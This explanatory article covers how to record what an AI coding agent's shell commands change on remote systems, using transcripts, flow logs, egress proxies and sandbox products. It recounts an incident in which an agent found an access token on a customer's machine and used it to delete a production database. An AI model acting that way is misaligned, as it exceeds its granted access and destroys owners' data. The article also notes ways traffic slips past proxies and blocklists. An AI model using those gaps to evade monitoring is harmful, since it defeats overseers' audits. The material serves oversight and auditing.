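# Recording what an AI agent's shell commands change on remote systems: egress proxies and connection logs

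## How does a shell command change a remote system, and where can that be recorded?

A coding agent is a large language model joined to a program, the harness, that carries out the actions the model chooses. Much of this work goes through a shell, which reads a line such as `git push` and starts the programs it names. Some of those programs only touch files on the agent's own machine, while others send data to computers that belong to someone else, such as a code host, a package registry or a customer database. A remote effect is a lasting change that this data causes on those computers. Deleting the agent's working folder does not undo it, and the owner of the agent's machine may not be able to see it directly. Records of outbound traffic are one way to find out afterwards what an agent changed, but how much they reveal depends on what happens between the command and the remote system.

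### From the command to the server

The command `curl https://api.example.com/status` runs curl, a program that exchanges data with a web address. The model writes the command as text, and the harness passes it to a shell. The shell splits the line into words, finds the program named curl and starts it. A running program is called a process. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, runs each shell command in a separate process, according to the company's tool reference. That process can start others.

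A command's text can change between the model's tool call and the program it runs, before anything reaches the network. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes five hand-overs along the way, at each of which one piece of software writes the command out and the next parses it. In the paper's collection of 47,828 shell calls from developers' Windows machines, Claude Code's Bash tool had altered 12.0% of the calls that carried code, escape sequences or long text. Where backslashes changed, the wrong action ran without any reported error 80.7% of the time. Short plain commands came through intact, so the problem affects long inline scripts more than commands like `git push`.

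The process is the client, the side that starts the exchange, and the remote machine is the server. curl's *Networking simplified* describes the steps. Machines locate each other by numeric IP addresses, but commands usually contain names, so the client first requests the IP address of `api.example.com` from a Domain Name System (DNS) server. It then opens a Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) connection, which carries bytes in both directions and delivers them complete and in order. The client also specifies a port, a number that identifies one service on the server. Encrypted web traffic uses port 443 by default.

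Because the address begins with `https`, the two sides then carry out a handshake using TLS (Transport Layer Security), an encryption protocol. The server presents a certificate for its name, and both sides agree on keys. After that, a machine in between can relay and count the bytes but cannot read them.

The client now sends the HTTP request that the command was run to make. HTTP is the protocol of the web. According to curl's *HTTP basics*, a request consists of a first line with a method and a path, then headers (named fields, such as the host or an access token), then optionally a body. A GET request fetches something and normally has no body. A POST request sends data, often to create a record, and a PATCH request changes part of an existing record. A request that can change the server's state is called a mutating request. The server sends back a response with a status code (200 for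 success, 403 for a refusal), headers and usually a body. The client can then close the connection or keep it open for the next request.

A client that uses a proxy connects to it instead of directly to the server. The proxy opens a second connection to the server and passes data between the two. If all outbound traffic has to go through the proxy, it is called an egress proxy, and whoever runs it can allow, refuse and record that traffic.

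### Command, connection, request, effect

The curl example has one command, one connection and one request, so they are easy to confuse. The command is text that a shell receives. The connection is a channel between two machines, and the request is a message sent through it. The remote effect is any lasting change the server makes in response, and in the example there is presumably none. With more complex commands, the numbers of commands, connections and requests differ.

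A single `npm install` can easily send hundreds of requests. npm, the standard package manager for JavaScript, reads a project's list of dependencies and downloads each of them, along with everything they depend on, from a registry, a public store of packages. According to npm's documentation, each install also automatically runs an audit, which sends the registry a description of the project's dependencies and requests any known vulnerabilities. Before npm 12, npm also ran dependencies' install scripts by default, and such a script can contact any server. npm now runs these scripts only if someone has explicitly allowed them, a change announced in GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026).

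Even a single curl command can send more than one request. With its retry option on, curl tries again after certain failures. Curl's *Available --write-out variables* lists one counter for these retries and another for new connections. The two counts can differ because several requests can share one connection.

A single request can also have several effects. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* describes a case at the hosting company Railway. A customer's agent found an access token on the customer's machine and used curl to send one POST request to Railway's API (application programming interface, the set of requests that a service accepts from other programs). The request body contained an instruction to delete a storage volume that held a production database. The deletion ran immediately and cascaded to related records, so the backups also looked unavailable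 in the dashboard. Railway later recovered the data, and it now waits 48 hours before making API deletions final.

Many requests change nothing on the remote system, and some are never sent. *How networks fit together* compares two curl commands that fail before sending a request, one because the host name does not exist and the other because nothing answers on the port. A server can also refuse a request it receives, for example because the token lacks permission, and then normally nothing changes either.

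When a request is sent but no response is recorded, the client cannot tell whether the server acted on it. This is an unknown outcome. Resending the request is risky because it may create a duplicate if the first one succeeded. A command that fails may also have changed the remote system. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a command can change part of its environment before returning a nonzero exit status, the number that signals failure, and that a log containing only the failure hides external effects that are still in place when the command is retried.

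### An invented session

The session below is an invented example, used from here on. An agent uses npm 12 to maintain a small JavaScript package for a company. It runs five commands in one afternoon.

| | Command | What the programs send | What the agent gets back |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | `npm install` | Many GET requests to the npm registry, and an audit request | "added 214 packages" |
| (b) | `git push origin main` | New commits, over HTTPS, to the company's code host | The old and new commit identifiers of `main` |
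| (c) | `npm publish` | The files of version 2.3.1, to the npm registry | The package name and "2.3.1" |
| (d) | `curl --max-time 30 -X POST` to the code host's API | One request to create an issue | Exit status 28, a timeout after 30 seconds |
| (e) | `python sync_status.py` | 40 PATCH requests to a customer-records API, over one connection | "done" |

A commit is a saved set of changes to the code. `git push` copies new commits from the agent's machine to the shared repository, in this example to its primary branch, `main`. Publishing makes a version of the package available for anyone to install. An issue is an entry in a project's list of bugs and tasks. The Python script in (e) reads a file of customer numbers and changes the billing status of 40 customers, sending a separate request for each one.

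Command (a) mostly fetches, and its remote effects are probably trivial unless someone has allowed an install script. Commands (b) and (c) each change something that other people use, and both print what they did. In (d), curl sent the whole request before the 30 seconds ran out, so the issue may exist. The exit status doesn't show whether the request was sent, because curl also returns 28 when it times out before the connection opens. Command (e) changed more records than the rest of the session combined but printed only one word.

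### Why the transcript is not enough

The harness records the model's messages, the tool calls and their results in the agent's transcript. For (e), the transcript contains the command and "done", which is normal for such tools. In Anthropic's reference for Claude Code, the result of a Bash call has four fields: the command's ordinary output, its error output, a flag for interruption and a flag for images. The transcript would hold 40 lines about the customers if the script had printed each response, but it didn't, and none of the fields records network traffic.

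Claude Code can also attach a list of the files that a command changed. Anthropic describes the list as best effort, and it covers files in the local Git repository, so it does not include a customer record changed on another company's server. The first version of the harness examined in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) has the same limit. According to the shell tool description that the model receives, a command's side effects can include network calls, and the harness does not track these side effects as changed files.

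Limits on output length and running time also make the record less complete. By default, Claude Code reads back at most 30,000 characters of a command's output. A command that reaches its time limit, two minutes unless the model specifies a longer one, usually moves to the background and keeps running. Any later requests it makes go out after the harness has returned a result for the call.

*ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026), which describes a system for joining agent traces to machine records, frames the general problem as one of where the recording happens. An agent trace records what passes through the harness, so it may miss the effects of a tool that starts another process or calls a library that makes a network request. A shell command in the trace also does not prove that the corresponding process ran. Anyone investigating (e) should read the source of `sync_status.py`, but the source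 only shows what the script would send given some input file and some responses, and the file may have changed since.

The transcript is still needed because it is usually the only record that ties an action to the instruction behind it. Knowing which process connected to a server is not enough to identify the agent action that led to the connection, as Wong and Chen also stress. When several agents share a machine, someone who guesses wrong may blame one agent for what another did.

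### Three places to record

Better evidence has to come from the agent's machine, the network path or the remote system. Software on the agent's machine can record which process opened which connection and, with suitable probes, the content before encryption, but not what the server did with that content. A firewall or egress proxy on the network path can record every connection that passes through it, but it can record the requests inside only if it can decrypt them. The remote system can record the requests it received and the resulting state, but usually not which command sent the requests.

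Recording on the machine can slow the agent only slightly. In *AgentSight*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) use eBPF, a facility for running small monitoring programs inside the operating system's kernel, to log each process start and connection attempt. Over three development tasks, this slowed Claude Code by 2.9% on average. Wong and Chen's portable collector, which takes samples at intervals, added a median of 62.3% to 408.8% to running time, depending on the workload, and can miss a short process that starts and ends between samples.

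Such a recorder's output needs a lot of sorting. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tests a way of showing people the consequences of an agent's command. For one command, the raw trace was 165 KB and the useful report was 3.4 KB. The report distinguishes connections that the tracer observed from those the command only attempted, which matters for the failures described above.

Tying the events to the agent's decisions is harder. AgentSight uses the family tree of processes, matching file names and addresses, and timing within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentLoupe* that this fails for delayed actions and for actions by processes outside that family tree. A command that schedules a job for the night would be an example, because the request leaves hours later from a process that the agent's shell did not start. Their tool labels each exchange with the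 model and carries the label through processes, files and sockets (the endpoints of connections), with less than 8% overhead.

The main difference between records made on the network path is whether they cover connections or requests. simedw, in *How to force AI agents to use an egress proxy*, uses both a firewall and a proxy for this reason. The firewall can allow or block a connection to an address, but it cannot inspect the operation inside. The proxy decrypts the traffic, so it can act on methods, paths, headers and bodies. Tuist's *The network is the open side of the sandbox* describes a similar proxy that records each request's method, host, path, headers and timing. Command (e) would produce one line in a connection log and 40 in a request log. Both logs also contain traffic that no command caused. simedw found that Claude Code contacts Anthropic's API and fetches a configuration file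 from GitHub when it starts. Every step the model takes also sends a request to the model's provider.

The remote system's records are the closest to the effect, but they belong to someone else and identify an account or a token, not a command. Railway's API handled the agent's deletion as an ordinary authenticated request, the same way it would handle one from a deployment script. Railway could also establish and show that the data was still recoverable, which no record on the customer's machine or the network in between would have shown.

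## What does a connection log show?

A connection log records each exchange between two machines, but not its content. The usual entry is a flow record. *Specification of the IP Flow Information Export (IPFIX) Protocol* (Claise, Trammell and Aitken, 2013) defines a flow as a set of packets (the small units in which machines send data) that pass an observation point during some interval and share certain properties. Traditionally, these are the source and destination addresses, the source and destination ports, and the transport protocol. The client's operating system picks a source port number for each connection, so two connections to the same server can be told apart. The record also includes measurements, normally start and end times and counts of packets and bytes. A flow in this sense runs in one direction, so an HTTPS connection makes two flows, which some tools log on separate lines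 and others combine.

Keeping such records adds little overhead. Google says its *VPC Flow Logs*, which cover a customer's private network in Google's cloud, add no delay or performance penalty. The records are also hard for a program to avoid, because its packets have to cross the network interface even if it ignores a setting that points it to a proxy. The recorder doesn't need to parse the protocol, so it covers a push over SSH or a database connection as well as HTTPS. If packets went both ways, the record is good evidence that the two machines were in contact at that time.

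### Where the records come from

Routers were the first common source of connection logs. NetFlow is Cisco's format for router flow records, and IPFIX is the open standard that grew out of it. IPFIX separates measuring flows, sending the records and collecting them into different processes, so a company can gather records from different makers' equipment in one place. These records usually contain little more than the basic fields above.

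A Linux machine that runs a firewall or translates addresses already keeps a connection tracking table, which lists current connections. Entries disappear when connections end, so keeping a log means saving connection events as they happen. Debian's *CONNTRACK(8)* describes a command that prints these events live, and it warns that they can overrun the buffer if the program reading them is too slow. According to the Linux kernel's *Netfilter Conntrack Sysfs variables*, timestamps and the byte and packet counters are off unless an administrator enables them.

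Zeek, an open-source network monitor, reads a copy of the traffic and writes one line per connection, covering both directions. The example on the manual's *conn.log* page is a curl request to an unencrypted test site, in which the client sent 77 bytes and received 295 in 0.25 seconds. Because the traffic is unencrypted, the manual can show that the 77 bytes are exactly the text of the GET request. The line also includes the protocol Zeek inferred, an identifier that links the line to Zeek's other logs, and a short code that records, in order, who opened the connection, whether each side sent data, and who closed it. Zeek calculates the byte counts for TCP from sequence numbers, and according to its documentation they can be wrong, for example on large connections.

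Cloud providers record flows outside the customer's virtual machine, so a program running on that machine can't reach the log. They also add information they have about the customer's equipment. The fields listed in *Flow log records*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, include the account, the virtual machine, and whether the firewall rules accepted or rejected the traffic. Since June 10, 2026, AWS can also include the tags that customers attach to their machines.

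A DNS query log can supply the host name, which none of these fields contains. In Zeek's example, the client made a DNS lookup about 0.12 seconds before it opened the connection. A log of that lookup and its answer links the numeric address to the name the program asked for. The link is weaker if the machine had the answer in a cache, because it then sends no query. According to AWS's *Flow log limitations*, flow logs leave out queries to Amazon's own DNS server, so a customer who relies on that server needs a separate query log.

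### The invented session as log lines

The five commands might look like this in a log that combines both directions. The numbers are invented, and the letters on the left would not be in the log.

```
     start     secs  from            to                 bytes out   bytes in  packets out/in
(a)  14:02:11   6.8  10.0.1.5:41822  192.0.2.10:443        38,410  3,214,880  812/2,318
(b)  14:31:40   1.9  10.0.1.5:41876  198.51.100.20:443    186,420      7,950  152/78
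(c)  14:36:05   1.4  10.0.1.5:41902  192.0.2.10:443        64,300      5,900  55/38
(d)  14:41:20  29.9  10.0.1.5:41931  198.51.100.20:443      2,310      4,870  11/9
(e)  14:52:03   8.7  10.0.1.5:41990  203.0.113.80:443      22,700     46,300  88/86
```

All five use TCP. The line for (a) is one of twelve similar ones, because npm opens several connections to the registry at once.

The byte counts show which way most of the data went. The install in (a) received about 84 times as much as it sent. The push in (b) sent 23 times as much as it received, and the publish in (c) sent 11 times as much. Someone who knows which address is the registry and which is the code host could guess from these lines that the agent downloaded packages, then uploaded something to each. The lines don't show which branch the push changed or which version the agent published. They also don't show whether either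 upload succeeded, since a server can refuse a push or a package after receiving all of it.

Commands (d) and (e) break the rule that a command that makes changes sends more than it receives. In (d), most of the bytes in both directions belong to the TLS handshake, in which the server's certificates alone can take several kilobytes. In (e), the customer-records API returns the full record after each change, so the script received twice what it sent. From the byte counts alone, a reader would think (e) only read customer records, but it changed 40 of them.

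A reader can use the byte total on the single line for (e) to check a guess about the number of changes. If someone runs the script against a test server and finds that each request takes about 530 bytes, then 22,700 bytes is consistent with 40 requests plus a handshake, but not with 4 or 400. This works for HTTP/1.1, but HTTP/2 compresses repeated headers, so later requests are smaller. The byte total still wouldn't show which customers the script changed, or whether the API refused some of the requests.

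For (d), the log shows that curl reached the server, which exit status 28 left unclear. The connection opened, 2,310 bytes went out, and the connection then lasted until the time limit. If the server had not replied, Zeek would have marked the line S0, its code for an attempt without a reply. So the request very probably left the machine. Whether the code host created the issue is still unknown, because the 4,870 bytes received are roughly what a handshake brings, and a connection log cannot distinguish handshake bytes from the start of a response.

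### Shared addresses and shared connections

The guesses above assumed that each address belongs to one service, but many sites and APIs sit behind a content delivery network, a company that answers requests on their behalf from its own machines. Thousands of unrelated sites can share one of its addresses. If the customer-records API in (e) used such a network, 203.0.113.80 would identify only the network. A DNS log helps, but if two names resolve to the same address within the same minute, it doesn't show which one a connection was for. The developer nathanfhh (2026) notes in *Day 23｜看得見也有邊界* that virtual private networks and encrypted DNS also make a destination harder to identify. The server name that a client sends at the start of a TLS connection often identifies the service, and a later section covers it.

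Several commands can also share a connection. SSH can keep one connection open and reuse it for later pushes, and a background program can do the same for any number of commands. The log then has one entry for the whole connection, and its start time matches only the first command.

HTTP/2 takes this further by letting a client send many requests at once over one connection, with their pieces interleaved. With older HTTP, a packet capture of (e) might show 40 similar bursts, one after another. If the script had sent its requests in parallel over HTTP/2, even a packet capture might not show how many there were. HTTP/3 also interleaves requests, but it runs over UDP, which has no handshake or closing signal of its own, so the recorder needs a rule for when a connection has ended. By default, Linux connection tracking removes its entry for a two-way UDP exchange after 120 seconds of silence,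 so an HTTP/3 connection that pauses for longer can appear as two.

When several agents run in sandboxes behind a gateway that translates addresses, the gateway replaces each sandbox's address with its own, so a log taken outside the gateway shows a single client. Debian's *README.conntrack* has a sample entry from such a gateway. A machine behind the gateway, 192.168.17.21, connects to port 443 of an outside server, and the server's replies go to the gateway's public address, 129.125.100.246. Because the entry contains both addresses, a reader can use it to match a line in the outside log to the right sandbox. Ubuntu's *natlog* documents a tool for saving these pairings. Recording the original address is easier in AWS because a flow log on the sandbox's own interface keeps it, as AWS's *Flow log record examples* shows.

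Some of an agent's activity doesn't get its own line in a connection log. nathanfhh recorded all traffic from a container running Claude Code while the agent did a web search. The search returned results from other sites, but the container contacted only Anthropic's API because Anthropic's servers ran the search. A connector to Google Drive worked the same way. This doesn't affect shell commands directly, but an agent that also has such connectors may change a remote document without its own machine connecting to the document's host.

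### Flows that the log misses or distorts

A busy network carries so many packets that some recorders examine only a sample. If a recorder picks one packet in N at random, the probability that it misses a flow of k packets entirely is

(1 − 1/N)^k

For N = 1,000, the chance that sampling misses all 20 packets of command (d) is 98%. The chance is 84% for the 174 packets of (e) and 79% for the 230 packets of the push. It is only 4% for a single connection of the install, with 3,130 packets, and at least one of the install's twelve connections is practically certain to be logged. Sampling therefore records the bulk downloads, which matter least here, and tends to miss the short exchanges in which an agent changes something.

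Google Cloud always samples packets, and customers cannot set the first sampling rate, which depends on how busy the physical machine is. In the examples in *VPC Flow Logs* (Sachs and Raz, 2025), the rate ranges from every packet on a quiet machine to one in 1,000 on a very busy one, which is a realistic worst case. At 10,000 packets, the reported count is accurate to within about 7% on the median machine and 54% on the busiest 0.1% of machines, with 95% confidence. The paper's formula puts the error at 196/√c percent, where c is the number of sampled packets. This implies that the median machine samples very roughly one packet in twelve, and at that rate the log would miss a 20-packet flow about one time in six.

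A flow that gets into the log can look much larger than it was. Google scales the counts up to account for the packets it didn't examine, so a single packet sampled at a rate of one in 1,000 would appear as about 1,000 packets in the log. The estimate is good over millions of packets but nearly useless for one API call. Customers can control a second sampling step, which by default discards half of the entries in logs set up through Google's Compute Engine API.

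AWS's flow logs can miss traffic when the service runs out of capacity. It then writes a record marked SKIPDATA, which can represent several missed flows. An investigator should check for these records before concluding, for example, that nothing went to the package registry between 15:00 and 16:00.

The timing in these logs is also coarse. AWS groups the packets of a flow over an aggregation interval of up to 10 minutes by default, or 1 minute if the customer chooses. On virtual machines built on Nitro, Amazon's own server hardware, the interval is always 1 minute or less. The recorded start can be up to 60 seconds late, and the records typically arrive 5 to 10 minutes after the interval ends. Google's interval is 5 seconds by default and can be as long as 15 minutes. A connection that crosses the boundary between two intervals produces separate records in each, so there can be more records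 than connections. With one-minute intervals, that would happen to a 30-second connection like (d) about half the time.

A connection log can include packets that never left the network. Google Cloud samples outgoing packets before it applies firewall rules, so blocked packets can still be logged. Replies from the remote system are better evidence that the traffic got out.

### Guessing the activity from encrypted traffic

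Encryption leaves packet sizes and timing visible, and researchers have trained classifiers to infer from them what a program was doing. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested this on agents in *ANT*. They ran five agent set-ups through 20 tasks, for a total of 3,114 runs, captured every packet, and used the agents' session logs to label the purpose of each stretch of traffic. They then masked the network addresses and applied 13 existing classifiers to the traffic.

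The best classifier identified which of five kinds of task the agent was doing with 72.7% accuracy, and the worst with 43.1%. For single steps, such as a search or writing code, eight of the classifiers chose among 47 groups and were right between 35.5% and 46.2% of the time. Nearly all the correct answers came from the ten most common groups.

The classifiers also had to identify malicious runs, and all 13 had accuracies above 0.90. Those accuracies are weak evidence that they can do so, because 189 of the 209 test runs were harmless and a program that always answered "harmless" would score 0.904. Four of the classifiers caught nearly every attack on a website, which involves unusual traffic, but no cases of an agent writing malicious code, which produces traffic like that of ordinary coding. Correct and incorrect customer updates likewise differ only in content. The study also doesn't test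 real pushes or publishes, because harmless tasks that changed something ran against simulated local services.

Other studies of agents report better results on easier questions. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reports that *AgentPrint* identifies which agent produced a given piece of traffic with an F1 score of 0.866 (F1 combines false alarms and misses, and 1 is perfect). In *From Privacy to Workflow Integrity* (2026), an observer of messages between agents identified the type of task 67% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

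High scores in this field often come from the way researchers split their data. Sharma, Saini and Behl (2026), in *The Split Protocol Decides the Result*, trained and tested one model on recordings of 15 mobile apps. When they divided the connections at random, its F1 score, averaged over the categories, was 0.992. When they kept each recording on one side of the split, the score fell to 0.567. Because each recording contained a single app, the model had mostly learned to recognise recordings instead of apps. On a month of traffic from a national research network, taking the training and test data from different days made no difference, but testing on servers the model had never seen cut the score from 0.780 to 0.588. *Shortcut in Generalization* (2026) found drops of 31 to 55 points on one dataset, and 23 to 24 on another, when the training and test traffic came from different client machines.

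An agent in a fresh sandbox that calls an unfamiliar API is closer to the harder tests. On the second dataset of Sharma and colleagues, a classifier that used only the server's address scored about 0.77, almost as well as the full model, which suggests that much of the evidence is the address itself. The address-only classifier fell to 0.026 on unseen servers. Flow records also contain less information than these studies used, because they give only totals and not the size and time of each packet. For a log like the one above, a list of known addresses is probably more useful than a trained classifier.

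### From a connection to a command

A network flow record has no field for the process that sent the traffic. AWS can add the identifier of a container (an isolated environment for running programs), but if several containers share a task, the field gives the first container, which may not be the sender. If each agent session has its own container or virtual machine, the flow record is enough to identify the session. Identifying the command requires a second log, from the machine itself.

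On Windows this can come from Sysmon, Microsoft's system monitor. *Detecting Shadow AI* lists the relevant events: event 1 for each process that starts, event 3 for each network connection and, if enabled, event 22 for each DNS query and the process that made it. On Linux, kernel monitoring tools like AgentSight do a similar job. The investigator then matches the two logs by address, port and time. For (e), the machine's log would show that Python, started with `sync_status.py`, was using source port 41990 at 14:52:03. The transcript has a tool call with that command at the same time.

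The process that opens a connection is often not the one the agent named in its command. In (b), it would be a helper that Git starts for HTTPS, so the investigator has to trace the parent processes from the helper through `git push` to the shell. In (a), tracing the parent processes can distinguish npm's own downloads from a connection that an install script opened.

*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) describes a system that blocks harmful actions by coding agents and uses timing to link activity to tool calls. The harness notifies the system when each tool call begins and ends, and the system attributes to that call every request the monitored programs make to the operating system or the network in between. This is simple because the agent runs its tool calls one at a time. If several calls run at once, or a command has moved to the background, the time window alone is not enough to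 identify which command made a request.

Matching connections to processes by port can also fail. Operating systems reuse source ports, so if a clock is off by a few minutes, a connection can be matched to the wrong process. If a gateway translates addresses, the log outside it may show a different port from the one the process used. When several commands share a connection, the port identifies only the process that holds it open. And if the agent's traffic goes through an egress proxy, a log recorded beyond the proxy lists the proxy as the client for every command. Distinguishing the commands then requires the proxy's own log or one recorded between the agent and the proxy.

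## What does an egress proxy record, and what does it miss?

A connection log records the address of the remote machine but often not its name. An egress proxy usually records the name too, because the client has to send it the destination. The proxy can also refuse a connection before any data leaves. But traffic that goes around the proxy doesn't appear in its log, and the log doesn't show that anything is missing. A reader of the log therefore first has to find out how the traffic reached the proxy and whether it could have left another way.

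### Explicit, transparent and forced proxies

An explicit proxy is one that the client is configured to use. The setting is usually an environment variable, a named value that a program receives when it starts, such as `HTTPS_PROXY=http://127.0.0.1:3128`. Here 127.0.0.1 is the loopback address, which always refers to the machine itself, and 3128 is the port where the proxy listens. A program that follows the variable connects to the proxy and tells it which server to reach. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a proxy of this kind. Its documentation, reprinted in *zerobox-network-proxy 0.3.3*, describes one listener on port 3128 for HTTP and another on port 8081 for SOCKS5, a relaying protocol that can also carry traffic other than HTTP.

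Programs can ignore the variable. Many HTTP libraries follow it, but SSH doesn't. If the push in (b) had used SSH instead of HTTPS, it would have gone straight to the code host, and the proxy wouldn't have logged it.

A transparent proxy needs no setting in the client. The client looks up the server's address and opens a connection to it, but a rule in the operating system or on a router redirects the packets to the proxy. The proxy answers in the server's place and opens its own connection to the original address. The client doesn't give the proxy the server's name directly, so the proxy has to read it from the traffic, either in the Host header of a plain HTTP request or in the server name (SNI) at the start of a TLS connection. Redirection catches programs that ignore environment variables, but only for traffic the rule matches. A rule for ports 80 and 443, the standard web ports, would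 miss SSH on port 22.

Either design can work with forced routing, in which the sandbox has no way out except through the proxy. A program that ignores the proxy settings then fails to connect, and the user sees an error. If the proxy is set only through an environment variable, such a program can bypass it, and its traffic goes unrecorded.

An early experimental version of OpenAI's Windows sandbox for Codex cut off the network by overriding the proxy variables and replacing common network tools with dummy programs, according to OpenAI. Any other program that ignored the variables could presumably still connect. InfoQ (2026) reports that the redesigned sandbox runs commands under dedicated Windows accounts, and that firewall rules can control what those accounts reach. Blocking tools by name generally has a poor record. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*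 (Rashidi, 2026) cites a test of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub, in which between 69.0% and 98.6% were fragile, depending on the kind of bypass.

Several methods can stop commands from bypassing the proxy. Claude Code's sandbox gives shell commands no direct route to the network, according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*. On Linux, a relay program called socat carries their traffic to a proxy on the same machine. AgentBouncer, the blocking system from the previous section, controls the system call that opens a connection, and Joos and Pradel permit that call only for the loopback address and the proxy. The most thorough option is to run the agent in a virtual machine without a network card.

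### Plain requests and CONNECT tunnels

What an explicit proxy learns depends on whether the address begins with `http` or `https`. For an unencrypted address, the client sends the whole request to the proxy, with the full address in its first line:

```
GET http://api.example.com/status HTTP/1.1
```

The proxy reads the request's method, path, headers and body, forwards the request, and reads the response. It can log all of this, including the status code, in a record called a request capture.

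For an encrypted address, the client first sends a different kind of request, which contains only a host name and a port:

```
CONNECT api.example.com:443 HTTP/1.1
```

The proxy checks the host against its rules, looks up the address and opens a TCP connection to it. It then replies with status 200 and copies bytes in both directions. The client and the server do their TLS handshake through this tunnel, and the GET or PATCH request travels through it encrypted. The proxy can log the host, the port, the times and the number of bytes. It can't log the method, the path or the response unless it decrypts the tunnel, which the next section explains.

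Even the recorded host name is not fully reliable, because the client supplies it. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* documentation (May 2026 version) warns that code in the sandbox may be able to reach a host other than the one it named, since the proxy does not inspect the TLS traffic. A CONNECT entry is therefore good evidence of which name the client asked for, but slightly weaker evidence of which service received the data.

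If the invented session had gone through an explicit proxy that records its decisions but doesn't decrypt traffic, the proxy's log might look like this. As before, the letters are not part of the log.

```
(a)  14:02:11  CONNECT  registry.npmjs.org:443    allow
(b)  14:31:40  CONNECT  code.example.com:443      allow
(c)  14:36:05  CONNECT  registry.npmjs.org:443    allow
(d)  14:41:20  CONNECT  code.example.com:443      allow
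(e)  14:52:03  CONNECT  records.example.net:443   allow
```

The reader no longer has to work out which address belongs to which service. But apart from the time, the entry for the publish in (c) is identical to the entry for the install in (a), and the entry for the issue in (d) looks the same as the one for the push in (b). With the connection log, the reader could tell the install from the publish by their byte counts. A log of decisions can contain less evidence of a change than an ordinary connection log, so it makes sense to keep both.

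The entry for (e) covers all 40 customer updates. If the customer-records API had accepted unencrypted HTTP, the proxy could have logged each of the 40 PATCH requests, probably with a customer number in the path, and the server's response.

### What current agent products write down

Codex's proxy produces an event for each policy decision. The event contains the time to the millisecond, the decision (allow, deny or ask), the reason and which part of the policy it came from, the transport protocol, the server's address and port, the client's address, and the HTTP method if there is one. It can also include the conversation's identifier, which helps match the event to the agent's transcript. The documentation in *zerobox-network-proxy 0.3.3* states that these events intentionally omit full URLs, paths and queries. This protects any private data in a URL, but the events then can't show which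 customer record a request changed, even when the proxy could read the request. The listed fields also don't include a byte count or response status.

An organisation has to turn on several settings before it gets these events. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that Codex's commands have no network access by default, and that the network proxy, a separate option, and log export are also off. If network access is on but the proxy is off, commands connect directly and without restriction, so the proxy has nothing to record. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's own set-up, which has the proxy on and exports its decisions together with prompts, approvals and tool results. When security software flags something unusual, an AI triage agent reads these logs to find out what the user had asked for.

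Claude Code's sandbox is also off by default. When it is on, the proxy checks each host against a list of permitted domains, which starts empty, and a request for a new domain normally triggers a prompt. Anthropic's May 2026 documentation lists logging all network requests as one reason to replace the built-in proxy with a custom one. Users of the built-in proxy can therefore expect to learn about refusals and prompts, but they can't count on a history of permitted traffic.

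OpenShell, NVIDIA's system for running agents in sandboxes, logs much more. NVIDIA states that the proxy logs each outbound connection attempt, allowed or denied, with the host, port, calling program and decision. A sample line in the documentation reads:

```
NET:OPEN [INFO] ALLOWED /usr/bin/curl(58) -> api.github.com:443
```

The program's name helps match a connection to a command, though for (e) the name would only be Python, not `sync_status.py`. According to NVIDIA, OpenShell's events also cover decisions about HTTP requests and when processes start and stop.

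Docker's `sbx policy log` command lists the hosts each sandbox has contacted. Docker's *Policies* shows entries with the sandbox, the host, the rule that applied and the reason. Docker described the output of an earlier version of the command as aggregated summaries of allowed and blocked requests. In a summary by host, the push in (b) and the API call in (d) would probably share an entry.

| Product | What gets an entry | Contents | Default |
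|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Each policy decision | Host, port, protocol, decision, reason, method if known; no path | Off |
| Claude Code | Hosts outside the list lead to a prompt or refusal; logging all requests takes a custom proxy | Host | Off |
| OpenShell | Each connection attempt, allowed or denied, and HTTP policy decisions | Host, port, calling program, decision | One-line log on, JSON log off |
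| Docker sandboxes | Allowed and blocked requests, in summary | Sandbox, host, rule, reason | Available through a command |

A log of requests is more useful for finding remote effects than a log of decisions to allow or block connections. The proxy decides whether to allow a connection before the client has sent anything to the server, so the logged decision is the same whether the command then changes 40 records or times out. Most of the products in the table are mainly meant to keep agents away from hosts they shouldn't reach, and their logs help administrators adjust the rules. An organisation that wants evidence of what its agents changed will generally need to add a proxy that captures requests, like the one Tuist describes.

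### Tracekit Box: a signed decision for each connection

Two research systems from late 2026 go further than these products, in different directions. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes an open-source system in which a connection can't leave without a signed decision. Each job runs in its own micro-VM, a small virtual machine that starts quickly and, in this system, has no network card. Its only link to the host machine is a local channel with separate ports for commands, outbound traffic and start-up settings. A forwarder inside the virtual machine accepts ordinary proxy traffic and passes it to a proxy on the host.

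For a host on the list of permitted destinations, a connection goes through these steps:

1. The client sends a CONNECT request with the host name.
2. The proxy looks up the address on the host machine, and refuses private and internal addresses.
3. The proxy asks the signer, a separate program that the virtual machine cannot reach. The signer checks the request against its own policy and signs a record of its decision.
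4. If the answer is yes, the proxy connects to exactly the address it checked.
5. Before it forwards anything, the proxy checks that the server name in the TLS handshake matches the host in the CONNECT request.

If a host isn't on the list, the signer decides first, and the connection then waits up to two minutes for a person to approve it. Step 5 addresses the problem Anthropic warns about, where the client names one host and reaches another.

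The decision record contains only the kind of connection, the host and the port. A second record gives the result. For most HTTPS hosts, (e) would produce these two records, and neither would identify a customer. The system does decrypt connections to hosts for which it holds a secret. The virtual machine gets a placeholder, and the proxy replaces it with the real access token in each outgoing request and records the use. If the company had set up the customer-records token this way, (e) would presumably leave 40 records of its use. An investigator could then count the requests but not see which customers they concerned.

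The most unusual part of Tracekit Box's design is how it handles a recording failure. It refuses to start without a signer unless the operator explicitly asks for an unrecorded run, and if the signer stops responding later, the proxy refuses every further connection. A system that stops the activity when a safeguard stops working fails closed, while one that lets the activity continue fails open. Claude Code fails open by default in one respect. According to Anthropic, if the sandbox can't start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it, though an administrator can change this with a setting.

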